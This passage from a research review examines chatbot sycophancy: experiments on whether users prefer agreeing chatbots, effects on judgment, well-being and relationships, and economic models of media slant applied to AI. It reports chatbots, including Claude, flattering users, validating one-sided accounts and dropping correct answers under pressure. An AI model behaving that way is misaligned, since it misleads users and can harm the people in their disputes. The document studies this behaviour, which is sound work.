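Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how people respond to this agreement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit in which readers had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, the writer told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Participants given this dispute read either a reply saying he was not in the wrong and had tried to be considerate, or one calling the announcement insensitive.

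The third experiment used people's own conflicts. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out about half because they had not been through anything very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The final 800 discussed their conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathetic.

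The paper reports the differences between the two groups in points on a seven-point scale. Its confidence intervals also allow a rough conversion to *d*, because for two groups of equal size:

standard deviation ≈ (width of the 95% interval ÷ 3.92) × (√*N* ÷ 2)

For the intention to return, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.88 points, so the standard deviation is about (0.55 ÷ 3.92) × (√800 ÷ 2), or 1.98. The difference of 0.61 points then gives a *d* of 0.31.

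| Outcome of the live chat | Agreeing minus disapproving (points) | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | 0.63 |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.33 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 | 0.31 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 | 0.31 |

At a *d* of 0.31, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who used the agreeing chatbot would be keener to return about 59% of the time. The effect of agreement on people's view of their own conduct was about twice as large as its effect on their wish to return.

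The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about conflicts they have lived through. Participants who read the agreeing reply felt more in the right than those who read the disapproving one, by 2.07 points in the first experiment and 1.55 in the second. When they wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those who had read the agreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the disapproving one.

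One possible reason is that fewer than 10% of the agreeing chatbot's messages in the live chats suggested how the other person might see things. If the woman who quarreled with her sister had used that chatbot, she could have talked for eight rounds without having to consider why her sister took the work trip.

Participants didn't seem to notice the slant. In their written comments, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. People rated a reply higher when told a human wrote it, but agreement swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The preference for agreement didn't clearly depend on age, personality or experience with AI.

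The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The agreeing chatbot was fairly realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions. The disapproving chatbot was much less realistic because it had to condemn people's actions whatever they had done. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they might prefer a fair, mixed answer to either.

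Even after eight rounds of hearing that they were in the wrong, people were on average more inclined to return to the disapproving chatbot than not. Their intention to return was 0.61 points, or 13%, higher for the agreeable chatbot, which implies an average of about 4.7 out of 7 for the disapproving one.

### Choosing between three chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested which chatbot people would pick after trying several, something ratings of a single chatbot don't show. In the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, they asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it briefly with three chatbots called Models A, B and C. One supported the participant's views, another gave several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned the participant's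 reasoning.

More than half of participants (54.6%, with a margin of error of about four points) most wanted to keep talking to the supportive chatbot. The paper's test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. The result didn't depend on the topic people discussed or on which chatbot they tried first.

People who chose the supportive chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

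Mistaking agreement for better advice generally wasn't why people picked it. But people can feel understood without wanting to be told they're right.

The study can't fully separate a preference for agreement from a preference for sympathy. GPT-4o tends to agree with people even without instructions, so to make the neutral chatbot, the researchers added a second step that removed any validating or affirming language from its replies. That probably removed sympathy as well as agreement. Some of the 54.6% may have wanted a chatbot that seemed to care, which only the supportive one freely offered.

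Each conversation also lasted only three turns, which favors a chatbot that is easy to talk to. Users may need longer to see the value of one that asks hard questions. Still, the supportive chatbot's appeal lasted beyond first impressions. Participants in the team's three-week experiment kept rating it as more understanding and more helpful than the alternatives.

### Why people enjoy agreement

An agreeing chatbot often both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that the validation made conversations more enjoyable, while the one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain.

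*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments behind this finding. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, questioned it, or had no special instructions, while a comparison group chatted about cats and dogs. In the second, 1,019 participants discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5.

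The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some chatbots agreed with the person and others disagreed, either by presenting facts or by simply validating or disputing what the person said. A supporter of stricter gun laws might enjoy reading "You've clearly thought hard about this", but would be more likely to harden their view after reading a list of statistics that all supported it.

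If that is right, a pleasant chatbot would not necessarily make people more extreme. One that never compliments them still could, and they might be less wary of it because it doesn't flatter them.

Participants also tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Someone who sincerely wants an impartial chatbot could therefore choose one that agrees with them. This seems to conflict with the choice test, in which people who picked the challenging chatbot praised its objectivity. But those people were a minority who had chosen it themselves and were asking for advice on a personal situation. People who already hold a position on abortion may be quicker to attribute a chatbot's objections to bias.

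### Do people like flattery or dislike disagreement?

People may prefer agreement because they enjoy being flattered, because they dislike being contradicted, or both. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide some evidence that people dislike being contradicted. They made four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini: a default with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic.

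They first ran all four versions through standard tests. The table shows how often each version validated users, how often it told both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault, and how often its final answer to a factual question was correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

| Version | Validated the user | Cleared both parties | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
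| Objective | 50% | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 63% | 9% |

Another 200 Americans then used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default on any measure.

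The default version may already have been agreeable enough that more agreement added nothing. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the default chatbot behaved just like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Satisfaction with the default version was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

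People were about as satisfied with a version of the AI that gave in to almost any pressure as with one that often held firm. They were discussing opinions and never saw how the versions did on the factual questions, so this doesn't mean they knowingly preferred wrong answers.

Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because of how it expressed disagreement. It had instructions to point out problems in people's reasoning, to hold its position unless they offered new evidence or a good argument, and to be respectful. But people gave it an average rating of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

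### When flattery puts people off

Nearly half the people in the choice test preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side, and other research suggests that flattery can lower trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot that began with a balanced overview. The chatbot then either kept giving both sides or adopted the participant's opinion, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

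| Tone | Kept giving both sides | Came around to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the chatbot was complimentary, agreeing with users made it seem less authentic, and they trusted it less as a result. Agreeing in a neutral tone made it seem more authentic and increased trust. Judging by the paper's standard errors, either difference alone could be due to chance. The evidence that tone changes the effect of agreement is stronger but not overwhelming.

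Participants had good reason to be suspicious of the complimentary version, because they saw it change its position while praising their insight. A chatbot that agrees from its first message doesn't show users that warning sign.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Half the replies sounded like a machine and half like a close friend. Agreement raised people's trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when it sounded like a machine, but made almost no difference when it sounded like a friend. The effect on people's intention to return was also smaller in the friendly style, at 0.26 points compared with 0.83, though that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

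Both studies suggest that agreement is most convincing when it sounds like a sober judgment, so a user who watches only for gushing compliments could miss it.

People also lose trust when they catch a chatbot agreeing with something false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, those whose chatbot went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterward.

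Some users object to agreement about personal matters too. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines comments from ChatGPT users, some of whom complained that the chatbot didn't push back when people behaved badly. They worried that constant validation could encourage people to cut others off. Others defended ChatGPT's support, including a mental health professional who called it "an act of validation and healing".

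These comments come from people who had noticed the behavior and felt strongly enough to write about it, so we can't tell from them how common either opinion is. People who complain about flattery also don't necessarily stop using the AI that flatters them. In Elon University's poll, the people who said their AI companion agreed with them too much were still using one.

### What users do when Claude disagrees

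Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Some criticized Claude's first assessment, and others supplied a lot of detail from their own side. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

Some users no doubt press Claude until it gives in. In one conversation, a person who wanted praise for their writing went on to ask for an estimate of their intelligence based on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer.

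But part of the difference between 18% and 9% comes from how the researchers measured sycophancy. Their classifier considered whether Claude held its position when challenged, which Claude can only fail to do if someone challenges it. People who push back may also differ in other ways, such as describing more one-sided disputes.

Pushback also explains little of why sycophancy is so common in relationship conversations. If Claude gave in at the same rates there as elsewhere, the expected share would be:

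0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

The actual share was 25%. Lowering pushback from 21% to 15% would reduce the expected figure by only about half a percentage point. Unless Claude gives in far more readily on relationships than on other subjects, most of its sycophancy there must have another source. The most likely source is that Claude hears only one side of the story, which Anthropic also mentions as a reason.

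In the other 79% of relationship conversations, users didn't push back. Some presumably accepted an unwelcome answer, but others had no need to object because Claude had already agreed with them.

### Would people really come back?

None of these studies shows that people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, but participants didn't have to act on their answers. People who choose a chatbot for themselves also care about its price, its speed and how well it does their work, any of which could matter more than a slight preference for agreement.

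One of the few measures of behavior shows no preference for agreement. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version of the chatbot and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be chance. But conversation length is a poor measure of how much people like a chatbot, since they may write more when they are arguing with it.

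Many of the experiments also used old models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The age of the models matters more for estimates of how often chatbots agree with people, which can change between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Age matters less for findings about which responses people prefer, because the researchers told the chatbots whether to agree, and people also gave lower ratings to the objective version of the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

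Newer models may be better at disagreeing, though. When the person asked about anxious and clingy text messages, Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. The reply neither flattered nor condemned the person, and it took the whole conversation into account. The chatbots that people turned down in these experiments had instructions to condemn them, challenge them or withhold all validation, so the results don't show how many people would still choose agreement over a reply like Claude's.

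## Are users better off for the validation they choose?

Researchers have found no lasting benefit. Users usually feel better right after a validating conversation, but trials lasting weeks have found no later gain in well-being, and one found slightly lower satisfaction with other people. The average harms are also small. Heavy users do worse, though nobody yet knows how much of the difference chatbots cause.

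The answer affects how we should judge the companies that make chatbots. Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what serves them, an approach called revealed preference. If that holds here, a company that gives people the agreeable chatbot they picked is serving them well. If it doesn't, companies could satisfy their users while making them worse off. People might care too much about how they feel in the next ten minutes, or the harm might fall on somebody else, such as the sister.

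### The support people want from friends

In the first of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 Americans to describe a situation they wanted advice on. Participants then rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral, then rated the support they got. The table gives both results as *d*.

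| Kind of support | Wanted from close others more than from AI | Agreeing chatbot rated above neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (recognition of one's strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The agreeing chatbot did best on the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family, but no better than the neutral one on information. But the second column compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether either gave as much emotional support as a friend would.

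The third study tested whether such a conversation changes what people expect from a friend. Its 592 participants named the person they would normally ask, talked to one of the two chatbots, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). After such a chat, the woman who quarreled with her sister might not bother to call her mother. But participants only predicted how the conversation would go, and a real call might go better than she expected.

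### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth study, the researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use.

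People who used the agreeing chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70; *d* = 0.20), although they spent as much time with other people.

These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers had also classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, only preference for AI advice differed between the groups. The agreeing chatbot had no clear effect on how understood people felt by others, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how highly they rated themselves.

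The neutral chatbot is also an unusual point of comparison, because the researchers had removed validating language from its replies. The difference in satisfaction doesn't show that people would have been happier with their friends if they had used no chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to matching the people in users' lives. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the agreeing group, the gap was only 0.13. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step like this one:

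total difference in satisfaction = part linked to the gap + remainder

0.19 ≈ 0.08 + 0.11

The gap therefore accounts for about 41% of the difference. The rest was no longer statistically significant, but it is more than half the total, so on these figures the comparison with friends can't be the whole explanation. The analysis is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots but didn't control the size of the gap. Someone who had a bad week with friends would probably feel less understood by them and less satisfied with them, whatever the chatbot said.

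*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial, also found that people grew comfortable asking a chatbot for advice. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterward, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends (*d* = 0.62) or experts (*d* = 0.66), even after adjusting for how comfortable they had been at the start. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show how these attitudes would have changed without one.

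### Do people come to want it more than they like it?

If people kept returning to a chatbot they enjoyed less and less, their choices would be a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks.

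The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in one direction. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more humorous and more likely to express feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Relationship-seeking is related to sycophancy but distinct from it. As the model became warmer, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, across a somewhat wider range of settings than participants saw.

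At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much its users would like a warm chatbot a month later.

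Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month in every group. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had used a warm version were also nearly 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Overall, about 68% of participants came to want their chatbot more and 41% came to like it less. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both, so the 23% figure is not as bad as it sounds.

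The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern. The difference was about one in 11 between people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one. However, feeling sad that a conversation has ended is a mild form of wanting, much weaker than addiction.

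### Do people feel better weeks later?

The warm versions improved people's mood a little more than the cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, there was no detectable difference in their effects on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties).

A trial at the UK AI Security Institute also found no lasting benefit from a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked about a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group.

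Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, the groups did not clearly differ, and well-being in both was roughly back to its starting level. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who act on advice may be more ready to change something in their lives.

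The advice-following figures also rely on people's own accounts. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a decision directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants chose how to donate money after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbot more trustworthy than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions. People may take a chatbot's advice less often than they say, at least when giving to charity.

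UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a bot that listened and validated their feelings, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners, and it left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. But only the students who texted another person became less lonely.

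Those students, whose activity had helped most, were also the most likely to keep it up after the study ended, when they were free to stop. This gives some reason to trust people's choices, although no student had tried all three activities and picked one.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, analyzed conversations from 52 people who had used the companion app Replika for 21 days. How much they liked the app did not correlate with their well-being. But with so few people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.27 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link in either direction.

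### Heavy users

An average can hide serious effects on a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined ChatGPT use on the platform itself and in a 28-day trial. The 981 people who completed the trial had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On average, they ended the month less lonely but also less sociable. Those who spent the most time using it were lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence.

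The researchers didn't decide how long each person used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. They also examined about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Even in this group, most people rarely or never had conversations with signs of emotional involvement, though a small number showed such signs in more than half of their conversations.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed roughly 2,000 adults four times in a year. People who felt emotionally isolated turned to chatbots for company more often later on, and people who turned to chatbots for company felt more isolated four months later. If both links are causal, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

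In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots displace human company, but they measured time with others, well-being and later chatbot use in the same survey, so the order of events isn't clear. The estimated effect is also tiny. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of lost time with people. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeing chatbot didn't reduce time with others, though displacement might take longer.

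### The case for validation

Validation can help people who are upset. In three experiments by Benitez, Howard and Cheavens, people described something that had made them intensely angry to a researcher, who either validated or dismissed their anger. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* gives "Of course you'd be angry about that" as an example of a validating reply. People who received validation kept more of their good mood than those whose anger the researcher dismissed. As in the experiments that compared approval with condemnation, part of the difference may be due to the unpleasant reply worsening people's moods.

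The results are less encouraging when comfort is compared with no reply at all. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) asked 115 people, mostly students, to write about something stressful. Some then received a comforting note, supposedly from another participant, saying that the sender understood how they must have felt. Others received a note saying that they would know better what to do next time.

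Among people who had written about their emotions, only the second note reduced distress. They liked the comforting note, but it helped no more than getting no note. The second note also contained some unearned praise, since it told everyone "I admire the way you dealt with this situation", whatever they had done.

Comfort may work best as a first step. *As Strong as We Are United*, a study of women with breast cancer, describes a theory in which comfort and validation bring temporary relief soon after a painful event, while rethinking what the event means reduces its impact for longer. The chatbot in Li and Shih's anger study combined validation with rethinking, and validation added to the benefit of rethinking.

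Feeling understood by other people seems to do more lasting good. Psychologists use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for the sense that a partner understands, validates and cares about you. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness and Depression* (Urganci, 2021) studied 2,856 married or cohabiting Americans and found that those who saw their partners as more responsive had fewer symptoms of depression in a later survey, after adjusting for their earlier symptoms.

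Partners can also support each other. *Spillover Effects When Taking Turns in Dyadic Coping* notes that people who feel supported may be more willing to support their partner in turn. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student texting study, suspects that chatbots lack this exchange, since users never get to help them. That might explain why the agreeing chatbot in the three-week trial made people feel understood without making them feel closer to anyone else.

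The comparison with friends matters less to people who have none to turn to. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. Li's study recruited students, who were surrounded by other students. Dunn says that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit more. Nobody has shown that they do, and the most isolated people could also be the most vulnerable to harm.

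A chatbot can also help people reconnect. In another of Dunn's experiments, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to later have that conversation than people who used the AI for something unrelated. The woman could use a chatbot to work out how to begin a call to her sister, and the chatbot could still be kind to her as it helped.

### When is support warranted?

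Support is warranted if it fits the facts, and sycophantic if the chatbot would have given it whatever the facts were. One test is to imagine the sister describing the same quarrel to the same chatbot. It could truthfully tell each woman that her hurt was understandable, but it could not truthfully tell each that the other was entirely to blame.

This is why a chatbot can usually validate feelings after hearing one side, but should be slower to validate actions. Validating feelings still takes some care, because they can be based on a mistaken belief. If a man is furious about an affair that his wife isn't having, telling him "Of course you're angry, she betrayed you" confirms the mistake. Telling him "Anyone who believed that would be angry" acknowledges his anger without confirming the affair.

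Sometimes the facts support taking the user's side. A woman who describes her partner hitting her needs to hear that the violence isn't her fault, and a chatbot that presented his perspective would fail her. The neutral chatbots in these experiments are useful for comparison, but neutrality isn't always the right response.

The long trials varied how much the chatbot agreed with people, how warm it was or what they discussed, but didn't separate warranted support from unwarranted support. Their averages may therefore combine people the chatbot rightly reassured with people it misled. If a trial found no overall benefit, the first group could still have benefited while the second was harmed.

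### Costs to the other person

Well-being surveys also miss anyone who isn't using the chatbot. If the woman feels better after hearing that she was right, and then doesn't speak to her sister for another month, some of the harm falls on her sister. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality. Even if every user chose what was best for themselves, they would not be taking that harm into account.

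The evidence for such harm is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people less willing to make amends, but they compared agreement with disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with neutrality in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In the three-week trial, though, the agreeing chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice.

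These results are compatible. Disapproval may make people more apologetic, while agreement has roughly the same effect as a neutral reply. Repeated advice to put oneself first could still affect how people behave, even if one conversation doesn't change whom they blame.

The two people's interests can also conflict for good reason. Someone who finally refuses to lend money to a brother with a gambling problem may upset him and still be right. But what harms the other person often harms the user too, as when two sisters lose touch. Researchers would have to follow both people in a quarrel to measure these effects, and these trials followed only the user.

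## What does this demand do to the products that companies offer?

Companies competing for users tend to offer as much agreement as users will choose, which may be more than is good for those users. Economists worked out much of this reasoning decades ago for newspapers and office workers, and some have recently applied it to chatbots. But chatbots have not become steadily more agreeable so far. Companies also have reasons to limit agreement, such as lawsuits over harm to users and business customers who lose money from wrong answers.

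### Beliefs that people enjoy

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review many situations in which people avoid information that is free and could improve their decisions. Rea's summary for Carnegie Mellon University, also titled *Information Avoidance*, gives the examples of dieters who prefer not to look at the calories in a dessert and people at high risk of a disease who avoid screening. This behavior conflicts with a standard economic model, in which free information can't hurt anyone because people can always ignore it.

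Belief-based utility, the satisfaction of holding a belief apart from any use it has, can explain such choices. An answer then has two sources of value:

value of an answer = value of the better decisions it allows + pleasure (or pain) of believing it

Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister believes her sister could easily have skipped the work trip. Their mother would know whether the sister's boss had insisted on it. If the woman learned that he had, she would have a better idea of how to make peace, but she would also have to accept that she had been unfair. She may prefer not to ask, and a chatbot that never raises the question makes it easier to avoid.

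The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have argued that confidence can be useful because people who believe in their own abilities are more likely to persist with something difficult. Whether or not a pleasant belief is useful, a company can sell it, just as it can sell useful information.

### Newspapers that readers agree with

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models what happens when readers like news that fits their beliefs. In its example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could report this under the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another under "Turnaround in Sight", each quoting a different expert, without printing anything false.

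Readers in the model dislike being contradicted, but they also dislike obvious slant:

satisfaction = *u* − *a* × slant² − *b* × (story − belief)² − price

Here *u* is the basic value of having a newspaper, *a* is how much readers dislike slant, and *b* is how much they dislike contradiction. The story equals the facts plus the slant, so the slant that satisfies readers most is:

slant = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) × (belief − facts)

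If *a* and *b* are equal, the ideal story is halfway between the facts and the belief. If readers expected unemployment to rise by a full point and it rose by 0.2, the ideal story gives the impression that it rose by 0.6. A newspaper with no competitors prints this story because it can charge the most for it. If a second newspaper enters the market and all readers share a belief, both print this story, and only the price falls. If *b* is zero, neither newspaper slants the news.

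When readers disagree, the newspapers divide the audience between them and slant toward opposite extremes. Mullainathan and Shleifer see some benefit in this, because a conscientious reader who buys both newspapers can use each to correct for the other's slant.

That remedy may not work with chatbots, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, while a newspaper prints one story for all its readers. If the woman asks two chatbots about the birthday, both answers can be slanted in her favor, and she won't detect the slant by comparing them.

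A chatbot needs some indication of what a person believes to slant an answer toward them. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored users' beliefs more only when they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Personal details about the user made the models more emotionally aligned with that user, but whether the models also became less independent in their views depended on their role.

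### Agreeing in order to look reliable

Slant can also arise when people want nothing but the truth. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) point out that readers often can't check a report, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports seem plausible. An unreliable newspaper makes more mistakes, so it contradicts a well-informed reader more often. Contradicting readers is therefore a sign of poor quality, and a newspaper that wants to look reliable has a reason to avoid it.

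In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a new tax will raise prices. Half of all newspapers are always right, and the other half are right 80% of the time. If they all report honestly, the perfect newspapers will predict higher prices 70% of the time and the ordinary ones 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). So if a newspaper predicts higher prices, the reader's estimate of the chance that it is perfect rises from 50% to 53%, and if it predicts the opposite, the estimate falls to 44%. An ordinary newspaper with evidence that prices won't rise would therefore look better to the reader if it hid that evidence.

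The calculation changes if the reader later finds out what happened. An error shows that the newspaper isn't perfect, so the reader's estimate of the chance that it is falls to zero, while a correct prediction raises it to 56%. The newspaper's evidence is right 63% of the time, so the estimate averages 35% if the newspaper is honest and 20% if it hides the evidence. With these numbers, honesty is better for the newspaper's reputation if readers learn the truth more than about 38% of the time.

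Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in reports from a foreign war. They point out that local sports columnists, whose predictions readers can check within days, don't excessively favor the home team. In their model, competition also reduces slant, because a rival's report can expose an error. They found that television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election treated the two candidates more equally in more competitive markets, though this is only a correlation.

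By this reasoning, companies have a strong incentive to get checkable facts right and a much weaker one to be fair to the sister. A rival chatbot is unlikely to expose a biased verdict about the birthday, since the user gives it the same one-sided account. So even the more hopeful of the two newspaper models gives little reason to expect competition to reduce social sycophancy.

Employees face a similar temptation. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisors' opinions when their pay depends on subjective evaluations. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a boss who asks an employee to estimate a number. If the boss can check the answer only against a rough guess, they have to reward answers close to that guess, so an employee who can tell what the boss thinks will move the answer toward it.

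Preference training has the same weakness when raters can't check an answer and can only compare it with their own opinion. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest. An AI company could do the equivalent by giving less weight to users' ratings on questions they can't judge.

### Why users who check answers can still get agreement

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, applied this kind of reasoning to chatbots and found that a company that wants its model to look reliable may prefer answers that exaggerate how far the evidence departs from the user's expectations. Suppose a homeowner expects a repair to cost $1,000, but the model's evidence points to $2,000. A sensible estimate falls between the two, and stronger evidence moves it closer to $2,000. A model with strong evidence might say $1,900, and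 one with weak evidence $1,500. An answer close to the homeowner's guess suggests a weak model, so the weak model's company would rather it say more than $1,500.

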